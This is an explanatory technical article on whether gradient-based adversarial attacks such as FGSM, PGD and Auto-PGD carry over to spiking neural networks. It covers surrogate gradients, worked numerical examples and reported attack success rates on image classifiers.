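# Do gradient-based attacks on artificial neural networks carry over to spiking neural networks?

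## Spiking networks, surrogate gradients and adversarial attacks

The units in a spiking neural network (SNN) communicate by sending all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, over a series of timesteps. A unit in a standard artificial neural network (ANN) outputs a continuous value, such as 0.37, once per input. A spiking unit outputs a 1 (spike) or a 0 (no spike) at every timestep, so it conveys information through the number and timing of its spikes.

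Spiking neural networks (SNNs) are inspired by the brain, and the main reason to use them is to save energy. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021) points out that weighting a spike takes no real multiplication, because the chip just reads the weight from memory. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements in which an SNN used 0.66 millijoules to classify a handwritten digit, compared with 111 for a conventional deep network, and 102 to classify a small colour photograph, compared with 1,035. Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi run SNNs directly, and engineers have tried them in drones, robots and brain-machine interfaces, where power is limited.

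An attacker can make both SNNs and ANNs misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The standard methods for finding such changes follow the gradient, the rate at which the network's error grows as each pixel gets brighter. An ANN's weights determine that gradient exactly, but a spike in an SNN has no useful derivative, so the attacker has to replace the derivative with an assumed function called a surrogate gradient.

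### The spiking neuron

Most SNNs in deep learning use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its membrane potential is a running total that incoming signals raise or lower and that leaks away over time. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the potential drops back. The model dates to 1907, when Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and concluded that a neuron behaves roughly like a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor.

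Lun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, use a version that runs in discrete timesteps. For a single neuron with one input it reads:

u[t] = λ · u[t−1] · (1 − s[t−1]) + w · x[t] + b

s[t] = 1 if u[t] ≥ θ, otherwise 0

Here u is the membrane potential, s the output spike, x the input, w its weight and b a constant bias. The leak factor λ sets how much of the old potential carries over to the next timestep, and θ is the threshold. The reset factor (1 − s[t−1]) removes the old potential if the neuron fired at the last timestep.

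Lun and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and θ to 1 throughout. With those values, no bias and a constant weighted input of 0.7, a neuron that starts from zero goes through four timesteps like this:

| Timestep | Carried over | Weighted input | Membrane potential | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 (reset) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1 |

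If the input drops to 0.68, the neuron still fires at timesteps 2 and 4, so the next layer receives the same spikes as before. At 0.66, the potential at timestep 2 reaches only 0.99, so the neuron fires only once, at timestep 3. The neuron's output stays constant under small changes in input and then jumps, so its true gradient is useless to an attacker.

The reset above is "hard". Some networks use a "soft" reset, which subtracts the threshold from the potential and keeps the rest. Under the soft-reset equation that Eshraghian and colleagues derive, the same neuron with the same 0.7 input reaches 0.70, 1.05, 0.225 and 0.8125, so it fires once instead of twice. Setting λ to 1 removes the leak and gives the integrate-and-fire neuron, which is common in low-power chips because it saves a multiplication at every update. This neuron gives an event from ten seconds ago the same weight as one from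 a second ago. An attacker who wants to reproduce a network's behaviour needs to know which variant it uses.

A spiking network arranges many such neurons in layers, and each layer's spikes are the input to the next. The output layer usually has one neuron per class, and the predicted class is the one whose neuron spikes the most.

### Turning an image into timesteps

A still image has no timesteps, so the designer has to supply them. Direct encoding feeds in the same image at every timestep, so x[t] = x. The first layer receives continuous brightness values and converts them to spikes, as the neuron in the table does with its constant input of 0.7.

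Poisson encoding turns the image into spikes before it enters the network. At each timestep it draws a random number r[t] between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and sets x[t] to 1 if the pixel's brightness exceeds r[t] and to 0 otherwise. A pixel of brightness 0.8 spikes with probability 0.8 at each step. Over four steps it spikes 3.2 times on average, and it spikes all four times in about 41% of runs. The same image produces a different input each time, so an attacker also has to account for this randomness.

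Poisson encoding lowers accuracy when there are few timesteps. Lun and colleagues trained a spiking version of the 18-layer image network ResNet-18 with four timesteps on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.72% of test images correctly with direct encoding and 76.98% with Poisson encoding. Xu and colleagues use direct encoding in all their experiments, partly because it can cut the time to a decision by a factor of 5 to 100.

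Most neuromorphic processors accept only binary input, according to Lun and colleagues, though there are exceptions, including Loihi 2 and the Chinese chip Tianjic. An attack that adjusts continuous pixel values under direct encoding therefore applies to a deployed network only if the hardware accepts such values.

### Conversion and direct training

There are two main ways to build a working SNN. One is conversion, in which the designer trains an ordinary ANN and copies its weights into a spiking network of the same layout, where firing rates stand in for the ANN's continuous values. Copying alone loses accuracy because, as Xu and colleagues explain, firing rate is not a linear function of input, and some neurons fire too much and others too little. The designer then has to rebalance the weights and thresholds. The leaky neuron in the table shows this nonlinearity. It fires at half of all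 timesteps for an input of 0.7 but never for an input of 0.4, because at 0.4 the potential levels off at 0.8, below its threshold.

Direct training skips the ANN. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, show that an SNN is formally a recurrent network, one whose state at each timestep depends on its state at the last. The trainer can therefore "unroll" it, treating the copies of the network at successive timesteps as the layers of one deep network, and send the error backwards through all of them. This is backpropagation through time. For a first-layer neuron under direct encoding, leaving the reset aside, the chain rule gives its contribution to the gradient of the loss L with respect to a pixel x as

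Σₜ (∂L/∂s[t]) · (∂s[t]/∂u[t]) · (∂u[t]/∂x)

The middle factor is the derivative of a spike with respect to the potential. Because a spike is a step function of the potential, this derivative is undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else. A zero here makes the whole product zero. The surrogate-gradient method replaces this factor with the derivative of a smooth function in the backward pass only, so the network still fires binary spikes in the forward pass.

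Neftci and colleagues found a variety of surrogate gradient functions in use in 2019 and took this as a sign that training does not depend critically on the choice of function. Researchers have continued to develop new ones. *A2SG* (2026) proposes an asymmetric function that adapts across the network and over time, and reports that it consistently improves accuracy. An attacker therefore cannot assume that an unfamiliar SNN was trained with a standard function.

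The two routes can also be combined. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) reports the best robustness among SNNs from a hybrid method that starts by converting an ANN already made robust to attacks. A network produced by conversion alone was trained without a surrogate gradient, so there is none for an attacker to discover, but anyone who wants to backpropagate through its spikes must still choose one.

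### Gradient-based attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example relative to an image x that the network classifies correctly. A second image z is adversarial if the network assigns it to a different class, z is itself a valid image, and the distance between x and z is at most some bound ε (epsilon). For still images, the distance is usually the largest change to any pixel, written ℓ∞, so every pixel may change by up to ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a common bound is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image. *MPD-SGR* (2025), which proposes a method for making SNNs more robust, uses that bound as its standard setting.

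Such small changes work because their effects add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a unit that takes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If each input moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by ε · m · n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with weights of average size 0.01 and ε at 8/255, the sum rises by about 0.96, nearly the threshold of the neuron traced above. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, with an expected shift of zero, so the attacker needs to know which way to change each value.

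The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, gets those directions from one gradient calculation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L is the loss, a measure of the network's error on image x with true class y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it changes each pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε at 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made one ANN misclassify 89.4% of altered handwritten digits. Because FGSM ignores gradient sizes, an SNN attacker's assumed backward function only needs to get the signs right. If it returns zero for a pixel, FGSM leaves that pixel unchanged.

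Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵏ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is a projection that clips any pixel differing from the original by more than ε back to that limit. The attack may start from the original image or from a random point within the bound. The standard setting in *MPD-SGR* is seven steps of 0.01, so a pixel can reach its limit in four steps, leaving three in which the attack can reverse the change.

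*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test of robustness. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses for each image were close together. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. Their evidence came from ANNs, where the gradient is exact. An attacker on an SNN follows a surrogate gradient, so the conjecture gives no assurance that PGD comes near the worst case there.

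Even on ANNs, PGD can mislead. Croce and Hein blame its fixed step size, among other things, and propose Auto-PGD, which chooses the step as it goes. The attacker sets only the number of iterations. In the maximum-change version each update is

zᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + ηᵏ · sign(∇ₓL(xᵏ, y)))

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + 0.75 · (zᵏ⁺¹ − xᵏ) + 0.25 · (xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹))

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The second adds momentum by carrying over a quarter of the previous move. The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range at once, and can be halved at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts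 from the best point found so far.

With the same loss function and number of iterations, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 ANNs hardened against attack. The exceptions were mostly networks with gradient masking, meaning that they looked robust because their gradients were uninformative. A poor surrogate can produce the same effect in SNNs. However, Auto-PGD measures progress by the loss, which comes from the forward pass, and the forward pass of an SNN is exact. A poor surrogate can therefore send the search in the wrong direction, but it doesn't affect how Auto-PGD ranks the points it finds.

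Gradient-based attacks remain the usual tests of SNN robustness. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) lists FGSM, PGD and their variants as the most common attacks on SNNs, and *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats Auto-PGD as a standard benchmark.

Attacks are measured by their success rate, the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that the network gets wrong afterwards. Excluding images the network already got wrong keeps an inaccurate network from looking easy to attack. Xu and colleagues, for example, attack 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, with equal numbers from each class. Some papers instead report accuracy under attack, which is easy to confuse with the attack success rate. A network that classifies 90% of clean images correctly and suffers an 80% attack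 success rate has 18% accuracy under attack.

### Two senses of "carrying over"

An attack designed for ANNs can carry over to SNNs in two different senses, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one it measures.

Gradient-based attacks carry over in one sense, because the attacker can run FGSM, PGD or Auto-PGD on the SNN itself. The forward pass uses the target's own weights and spiking activity, and the attacker supplies an attack surrogate for the backward pass. Xu and colleagues set up their main comparison this way, keeping the forward pass fixed and changing only the backward function between runs. Success then depends on the attack surrogate, and the surrogate used in training may not be the best choice. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, found that an attacker could build stronger attacks by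 varying the surrogate's shape or parameters than by using the training surrogate.

In the other sense, the examples carry over. The attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and shows them to the SNN. If they fool it, they have transferred. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that models with different architectures and training data often misclassify the same adversarial example, though not equally in both directions. Examples made on one of their networks fooled a hardened version of it 19.6% of the time, while examples from the hardened version fooled the original 40.9% of the time. The attacker doesn't need the target's backward function. If the substitute is an ANN, its gradient is exact, and success depends only on whether the two networks misclassify the same images.

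Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, describe an attack of this kind in which the attacker copies the SNN's weights and biases into an ANN and makes the adversarial examples there. The ANN computes a different function despite having the same weights, because it replaces spikes with continuous activations that only approximate them. Lin and Sengupta cite earlier work that found the approach inefficient for this reason. They instead copy the weights into a second SNN with the same layout and attack that copy with surrogate gradients. They call this transfer as well, but if the copy has the same forward function as the target, it is the same classifier and only the backward function has changed. By the distinction drawn here, that is an attack on the SNN itself.

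Low success rates have different causes in direct and transferred attacks. A direct attack on the SNN can fail because the surrogate gradient points in the wrong direction, even when adversarial examples exist close to the input. A transferred example may fool the substitute network but not the SNN, because the two networks have different decision boundaries.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack on an ANN, the attacker knows the network's weights, its architecture and the function each unit computes, which is enough to calculate the gradient. Lun and colleagues assume that the attacker of an SNN has the same knowledge, including the spiking neuron's forward function. They picture someone who has obtained a neuromorphic device. The device does not store the surrogate gradient used in training, because running the network does not require it. Lun and colleagues call this the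 problem of invisible surrogate gradients.

They mean both that the attacker cannot see which backward function the designers used and that nobody knows which one would be best for the attack. Finding out which one the designers used would not reveal the best one for the attack, because the designers chose theirs to adjust weights, whereas the attacker needs one that gives the right direction for changing pixels.

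The scenario assumes that anyone who holds the chip can read its weights, which favors the attacker. It does not cover an attacker who can only feed the device images and record its outputs. That attacker has to estimate the gradient from how the outputs change when the image changes, or take it from a substitute model.

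## Why a spiking network has no usable gradient of its own

Under direct encoding, a small change to a pixel usually leaves every spike unchanged, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the derivative of the spike function is a Dirac delta, which is infinite at the threshold and zero everywhere else. The infinite value doesn't help an attacker, because a membrane potential hardly ever lands exactly on the threshold. Eshraghian and colleagues point out that if it does, the infinite value swamps every other factor in the chain rule.

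Zenke and Vogels (2021), in *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning for Instilling Complex Function*, tried training a network with the exact derivative. The network had one hidden layer of spiking neurons and two output units that did not spike. It learned poorly because no error signal could pass back through the spikes to the hidden layer. Training could still adjust the weights into the output units, since no spike function lies between them and the loss. An attacker, however, needs the gradient at the pixels, which come before the first spiking layer. Every route from the loss back to a pixel crosses at least one spike function, so the exact gradient is zero for every pixel, and FGSM with that gradient returns the original image.

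The timing of a spike can have an exact gradient, because a slightly stronger input can make a neuron fire slightly earlier. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (Gygax and Zenke, 2024) notes that a silent neuron has no spike time, and that methods based on spike timing need additional mechanisms to create or remove spikes. But an attack on a network that counts spikes works by creating and removing them. Spike timing also cannot change by a small amount in a network that runs for four timesteps, because a spike can only move by whole timesteps.

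### Where the surrogate enters the chain rule

To get from the loss to the pixels of a deep network, the attacker works backwards through the layers and, within each layer, backwards through the timesteps. Let δₗ[t] be the gradient of the loss with respect to the membrane potentials of layer l at timestep t. *General Self-Prediction Enhancement for Spiking Neurons* (2026) writes it as the sum of a term for layers and a term for time. For the leaky neuron with a hard reset, this becomes

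δₗ[t] = g(uₗ[t] − θ) · (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁[t]) + λ · (1 − sₗ[t]) · δₗ[t+1]

and under direct encoding the gradient for the image is

∂L/∂x = Σₜ W₁ᵀ δ₁[t]

Wᵀ is the weight matrix applied in reverse, from a layer's neurons to their inputs. The first term collects the error from the next layer at the same timestep, and the second collects it from the same neuron one timestep later. The second term shrinks by the leak factor at each step, and it is zero if the neuron has just fired, because the reset erases the old potential.

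The surrogate g replaces the derivative of the spike function. It is the only part of the formula that a white-box attacker lacks, but it appears at every spiking layer between the loss and the pixels, for every neuron and timestep.

The formula leaves out the effect of the reset. Raising a potential can trigger a spike, which then removes the potential that the next timestep would have inherited. Including this effect adds the term −λ · uₗ[t] · g(uₗ[t] − θ) · δₗ[t+1]. *General Self-Prediction Enhancement for Spiking Neurons* omits the term on the advice of Neftci and colleagues, because training is more stable without it. An attacker also has to decide whether to include it, and can't tell from the deployed network whether its designers did.

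*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) implements the substitution in a short custom function that emits a hard spike in the forward pass and returns 0.3 / (1 + (πv)²) in the backward pass, where v is the potential minus the threshold. The peak and width were tuned to the network's threshold of 0.5 and its normalised inputs. Other networks scale the width to the threshold instead of fixing it. *Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* explains that this choice determines which neurons receive a gradient and how large it is, which matters especially when training also adjusts the thresholds.

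### Sharp and flat surrogates

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines a surrogate function as one that is symmetric about the threshold, never rises as the potential moves away from it, and encloses an area of 1. Because the area is 1, the surrogate's integral climbs from 0 to 1, like a smoothed version of the spike function. The paper's supplement gives formulas for several common shapes. In the table, d is the distance between the potential and the threshold, and α sets the sharpness. The last two columns give values for α = 4.

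| Surrogate | g at distance d | At d = 0.05 | At d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular | α/2 if d ≤ 1/α, otherwise 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Triangular | α · (1 − αd) if d ≤ 1/α, otherwise 0 | 3.20 | 0 |
| Arctangent | α / (2 · (1 + (παd/2)²)) | 1.82 | 0.27 |
| Gaussian | (α/√(2π)) · exp(−α²d²/2) | 1.56 | 0.44 |

A larger α makes each function taller and narrower. According to Lun and colleagues in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, a surrogate that is too sharp causes gradient vanishing, where most gradients become zero, and one that is too flat causes gradient mismatch, where the gradient no longer reflects how the loss changes.

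*Noisy group neurons with synchronous resetting for high-performance spiking neural networks* (2026) attributes mismatch both to the surrogate's difference from the Dirac delta and to the surrogate implying outputs that the network never produces. With a smooth surrogate g, the backward pass treats each neuron as if it had emitted the integral of g, a graded value between 0 and 1 that the paper calls a fictitious spike, although the neuron emits only 0 or 1 in the forward pass.

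In *Learnable Surrogate Gradient for Direct Training Spiking Neural Networks*, Lian et al. (2023) let training adjust the width instead of fixing it by hand, to avoid both problems. An attacker who knew the designers' starting formula for such a network would still not know the final surrogate used in training.

### A worked example

Two output neurons with a threshold of 1 receive the same single input x and run for one timestep. Their potentials are

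u₁ = x + 0.45

u₂ = 3x − 0.9

The second class is the correct one, and a tie counts as correct. The margin m = s₂ − s₁ is the correct class's lead, so the attacker wants to push it below zero. The input starts at 0.5, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.1 in either direction.

At the start u₁ is 0.95 and u₂ is 0.6, so neither neuron fires and the margin is 0. Neuron 1 fires once x reaches 0.55, which is within the attacker's range, but neuron 2 would need x to reach about 0.633, which is outside it. The attacker can therefore create an adversarial example by raising x. The exact gradient is zero, so it doesn't indicate that direction.

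With a surrogate, the gradient of the margin is 3 · g(u₂ − 1) − g(u₁ − 1). The factors 3 and 1 are the neurons' weights. Three rectangular surrogates give three different answers:

| Half-width (1/α) | g for neuron 1 | g for neuron 2 | Gradient of margin | Attacker's move | Actual margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 | −2 | raise x to 0.6 | −1 |
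| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | lower x to 0.4 | 0 |

The narrowest surrogate misses both neurons, so the gradient vanishes. The widest gives both the same g, although neuron 1 is 0.05 from firing and neuron 2 is 0.4 away. Neuron 2 dominates the sum because it has the larger weight, so the attacker lowers x to suppress a neuron that was never going to fire, which is an example of mismatch. The wide surrogate's gradient is accurate only for the fictitious spikes. With half-width 1, these start at 0.475 for neuron 1 and 0.3 for neuron 2. Lowering x to 0.4 brings them to 0.425 and 0.15, so the fictitious margin falls by 0.1, as the gradient predicted, but the real neurons don't fire before or after the change.

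Any half-width from 0.05 to just under 0.4 gives the right direction here. The other shapes also give the right direction at α = 4, with gradients of −3.2 for the triangular surrogate, −1.0 for the arctangent and −0.23 for the Gaussian. A slightly flatter Gaussian, with α below about 3.7, gives the attacker the wrong direction.

Even the half-width of 0.25 is right only up to x = 0.55. Above that, neuron 2 also comes within its window, and the gradient jumps from −2 to +4. A PGD attacker taking small steps would therefore hover around 0.55, repeatedly entering and leaving the region where the attack succeeds. An attack that keeps the best point it has found would still succeed, but one that returns only its last point might not.

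### A measure of vanishing, and a limit on sharpness

*Efficient Surrogate Gradients for Training Spiking Neural Networks* (Lin et al., 2023) uses an early measure of gradient vanishing, the proportion of membrane potentials that have a nonzero gradient. This works for the rectangular and triangular surrogates, which are zero outside a limited range. It is less informative for the arctangent and Gaussian surrogates, which can become very small but never reach zero.

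Wang and colleagues instead measure how much of the surrogate's area lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does. For a neuron at distance x from the threshold (in this formula x is a distance, not an input), the degree of vanishing is

G(x) = ∫ g(t) dt, taken from −x to x

G is 0 at the threshold and rises towards 1 with distance. For the exact derivative of the spike function, all the area is at the threshold, so G is 1 at every other distance, which means the gradient vanishes completely there. With a sharper surrogate, G approaches 1 closer to the threshold.

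They prove that G is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as x grows. This holds because the area between −x and x grows at a rate of 2g(x), and g never increases with distance from zero. The published proof compares average slopes over neighbouring intervals, so it also covers surrogates with sudden jumps, such as the rectangular one.

Concavity gives a limit on sharpness. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. Let G now stand for the measure at α = 1, so that a surrogate with sharpness α has vanishing G(αx) at distance x. Then

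E[G(αx)] ≤ G(α · E[x])

where E is the average over whatever distances the neurons take. To keep average vanishing at or below a chosen level A, it is therefore enough to choose

α ≤ G⁻¹(A) / E[x]

The farther the potentials lie from the threshold on average, the flatter the surrogate has to be. A sharper surrogate has an integral closer to the real spike function, so Wang and colleagues use the largest α the bound allows. They base an adaptive attack on this rule.

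In the worked example, the distances are 0.05 and 0.4, which average 0.225. With A = 0.9, the rule for the rectangular surrogate is α ≤ 0.9 / 0.225 = 4, and α = 4 gives the half-width of 0.25 that succeeded. At this α, G is 0.2 for neuron 1 and 1 for neuron 2, so the actual average vanishing is 0.6, below the limit of 0.9. The bound on α also allows much flatter surrogates, including the half-width of 1 that failed, so satisfying it does not prevent mismatch. The rule therefore takes the largest α allowed. The choice of A also matters, because with A = 0.2 even the largest α gives a half-width of 1.125 and the wrong direction.

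The limit also depends on the surrogate's shape. For A = 0.87, which Wang and colleagues use as an illustration, G⁻¹(A) is 0.64 for the triangular surrogate, 0.87 for the rectangular, 1.51 for the Gaussian and 3.07 for the arctangent. The arctangent can be nearly five times as sharp as the triangular for the same limit on vanishing, because more of its area lies in its long tails. An attacker who changes the shape but keeps α the same therefore also changes the trade-off. In the example, all four shapes give gradients that point the right way at their limits for A = 0.87.

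G is an imperfect guide for attackers because it measures where a neuron sits within the surrogate's area, not how large its gradient is. With α = 4, a neuron at distance 0.24 has a G of 0.96 under the rectangular surrogate, which indicates almost complete vanishing, yet it receives the full gradient of 2. G also doesn't measure whether the combined gradient has the right sign. The theorem controls only vanishing, and mismatch is taken into account through the preference for a sharp surrogate.

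### How errors build up over layers and timesteps

In a deep network, the surrogate's values at successive layers multiply together. If the surrogate favours one route through the network over an equally important one by a factor of 1.5 at every layer, the first route counts about 58 times as much after ten layers. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Module Learning*, describe this magnification as an obstacle to training. They added shortcut modules that carry a more accurate gradient back to parts of the network, which raised the accuracy of a 34-layer SNN on the large image collection ImageNet by 3.46%.

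The gradient can also explode or vanish. *Training Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) tracked its average size from layer to layer and found that it exploded when the surrogate's parameter was too small and vanished when the parameter was too large.

*Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues, 2025) examined both the size and the direction of the gradient in a network of four layers with 64 neurons each, averaging over 100 runs. It used the surrogate 1/(1 + k·d)², with slopes k from 1 (flat) to 100 (steep). Flat surrogates carried a sizeable gradient further back through the network. The paper checked the direction of that gradient by its cosine similarity to the gradient from the steepest surrogate, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For flat surrogates the similarity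 fell towards 0, so updates far from the output became essentially random.

The comparison uses the steepest surrogate in place of the true gradient, because no useful true gradient exists, and it concerns gradients for weights. An attacker instead needs the gradient for the input pixels, which are further from the loss than any weight, so that gradient has to pass through every spiking layer.

In *DeepTAGE*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that membrane potentials can drift further from the threshold as the timesteps go by, which shrinks the gradients. A surrogate whose width suits the first timestep may therefore be too narrow by the last. The leak also shrinks gradients. With λ at 0.5, an error that travels back three timesteps through a neuron's potential keeps an eighth of its size. However, that loss is a real property of the neuron, and the attacker calculates it exactly.

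The effect of the surrogate's height on training depends on which paths the gradient can take. Zenke and Vogels compared a surrogate with a peak of 1 to a much taller version. Networks trained equally well with either when the reset was left out of the gradient. When it was included, the taller surrogate gave worse results, especially in deeper networks. Recurrent networks trained with the taller surrogate performed at chance level when gradients could flow through the recurrent connections, even with a single hidden layer.

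The chain rule explains the difference. In a plain stack of layers with the reset left out, every route from loss to pixel passes through g once per layer. Doubling g therefore scales all routes equally and leaves the gradient signs that FGSM and PGD use unchanged. The reset adds routes that pass through g more often, so doubling g changes the balance between routes. Skip connections, which let a signal bypass layers, can also change the balance by adding routes that pass through g less often. The unchanged signs help attackers on plain networks, because designers follow no common scale for g. The pedestrian network's surrogate has an area of 0.3, while Wang and colleagues train most of their networks with a triangular surrogate that has an area of 2, contrary to their definition.

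### Why training tolerates what an attack may not

Surrogate gradients train networks surprisingly well given all these errors. Zenke and Vogels tested this on an artificial task with ten classes, in which each input neuron fired exactly once and only the timing carried information. They varied the surrogate's slope and the learning rate together and found a wide range of combinations that reached high accuracy. Changing the surrogate's shape narrowed the range of workable slopes but did not substantially lower the best accuracy. Only a constant surrogate, which does not depend on the potential, failed, doing about as well as a network with no hidden layer.

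Van den Berghe and colleagues found the same tolerance when they trained an SNN to fly a small drone by imitating recorded commands. Slopes of 2, 50 and 100 ended up performing about equally well. But when the network learned by trial and error instead, flatter slopes did clearly better. The researchers attributed this to noisy gradients making the network explore more.

Gygax and Zenke give surrogate gradients a partial theoretical basis, which holds for noisy networks if the surrogate matches the noise. In a noisy neuron whose probability of firing rises smoothly with its potential, the exact derivative of the average output equals a surrogate gradient of the matching shape. For networks with several layers, they show that surrogate gradients correspond to the estimates of stochastic automatic differentiation, a method for differentiating programs that make random choices.

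Most SNNs have no such noise. As the noise approaches zero, the matching surrogate becomes infinitely steep, which brings back the original problem. Any usable surrogate for a deterministic network is therefore deliberately mismatched. To test the effect of this mismatch, Gygax and Zenke built a small network of steep sigmoid units, which do have a true gradient, and computed a surrogate gradient with a sigmoid a quarter as steep. A weight in the first layer affected the output through two paths with opposite effects. With their published values, the factor that determines the gradient's sign comes to about +0.003 with the true derivative and −0.006 with the surrogate. The flatter surrogate overstated the contribution of a unit that was barely responding, as in the worked example. Because the input multiplies that first-layer weight, the same factor determines whether the surrogate gives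 the input gradient the correct sign.

They also showed that a surrogate gradient is not in general the gradient of any function. If it were, the changes it predicts around a closed loop would add up to zero, because the function would return to its starting value. In their network the sum was not zero. So an attacker who follows a surrogate gradient is not reliably climbing even a smoothed version of the loss.

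Training can still work despite this, partly because it changes the weights. In the worked example, suppose a trainer uses the same half-width of 1 that misled the attacker and wants to lower the margin by adjusting the two weights. Each weight feeds only one neuron, so with any positive surrogate the trainer correctly raises neuron 1's weight and lowers neuron 2's. With a learning rate of 0.3, neuron 1's potential rises from 0.95 to 0.9875 and then to 1.025, so it fires after two updates. The attacker has one input that feeds both neurons, so the sign of its gradient depends on the surrogate's relative values at the two neurons, which a flat surrogate gets wrong.

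Weights in earlier layers affect many later neurons, and their gradients can have the wrong sign too, as Gygax and Zenke's example shows. But training makes many updates over many examples, and the weights can settle at values where the biased gradient still works. An attacker has to work with fixed weights, a single image and a small permitted change. These differences don't prove that attacks must be more sensitive to the surrogate than training is. The attacker also needs only one success per image, and can try several surrogates and check every candidate image with an exact forward pass, so a wrong direction may waste only one attempt.

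## How much attack success depends on the attacker's surrogate gradient

Xu and colleagues attacked the same SNNs using seven surrogate gradients. They left the forward pass unchanged and used Auto-PGD every time, so differences between runs on one network come from the surrogate. Each test used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), or 2,000 from ImageNet. They tried five perturbation bounds, from 0.0062 to 0.031 (about 8/255).

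Four of the seven surrogates have the shapes described earlier: arctangent, Gaussian (labeled erfc in the paper), triangular and rectangular. The other three are the piecewise exponential, the sigmoid, which is very flat, and the fast sigmoid, which takes less computation. The table gives attack success rates in percent for four cases. The first three use the full bound of 0.031. The ImageNet column uses 0.0062, because at 0.031 attacks with six of the seven surrogates succeed on more than 99% of images.

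| Attack surrogate | Directly trained VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Converted VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | SEW ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SEW ResNet-18, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6 | 94.1 | 92.3 | 79.7 |
| Gaussian | 90.6 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 69.9 |
| Triangular | 89.9 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 72.5 |
| Sigmoid | 78.8 | 41.7 | 64.3 | 61.2 |
| Rectangular | 75.1 | 90.2 | 85.1 | 43.8 |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6 | 21.8 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
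| Fast sigmoid | 17.4 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 67.4 |

VGG-16 is a 16-layer image network, and the SEW (spike-element-wise) ResNet-18 is a directly trained network with skip connections designed for spikes.

On the directly trained VGG-16, the attack succeeds on 94.6% of images with the arctangent surrogate and on 17.4% with the fast sigmoid. The network is the same in both runs, so adversarial examples exist for at least 94.6% of the images, and the fast sigmoid attack misses most of them. An evaluator who tried only the fast sigmoid would report that the network withstands more than four in five attacks. With a fifth of the perturbation, the arctangent attack still succeeds on 33.3% of images, more than the fast sigmoid attack does with the full perturbation.

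Results on the CIFAR-100 version of this network also suggest that the fast sigmoid's gradient is uninformative. With the fast sigmoid, the attack's success rate barely changed as the bound grew fivefold, going from 17.8% to 19.7% with a dip to 16.6% in between. A larger bound allows every change that a smaller one does, and more, so an effective attack should succeed more often. With the arctangent, the success rate rose from 61.8% to 99.0%.

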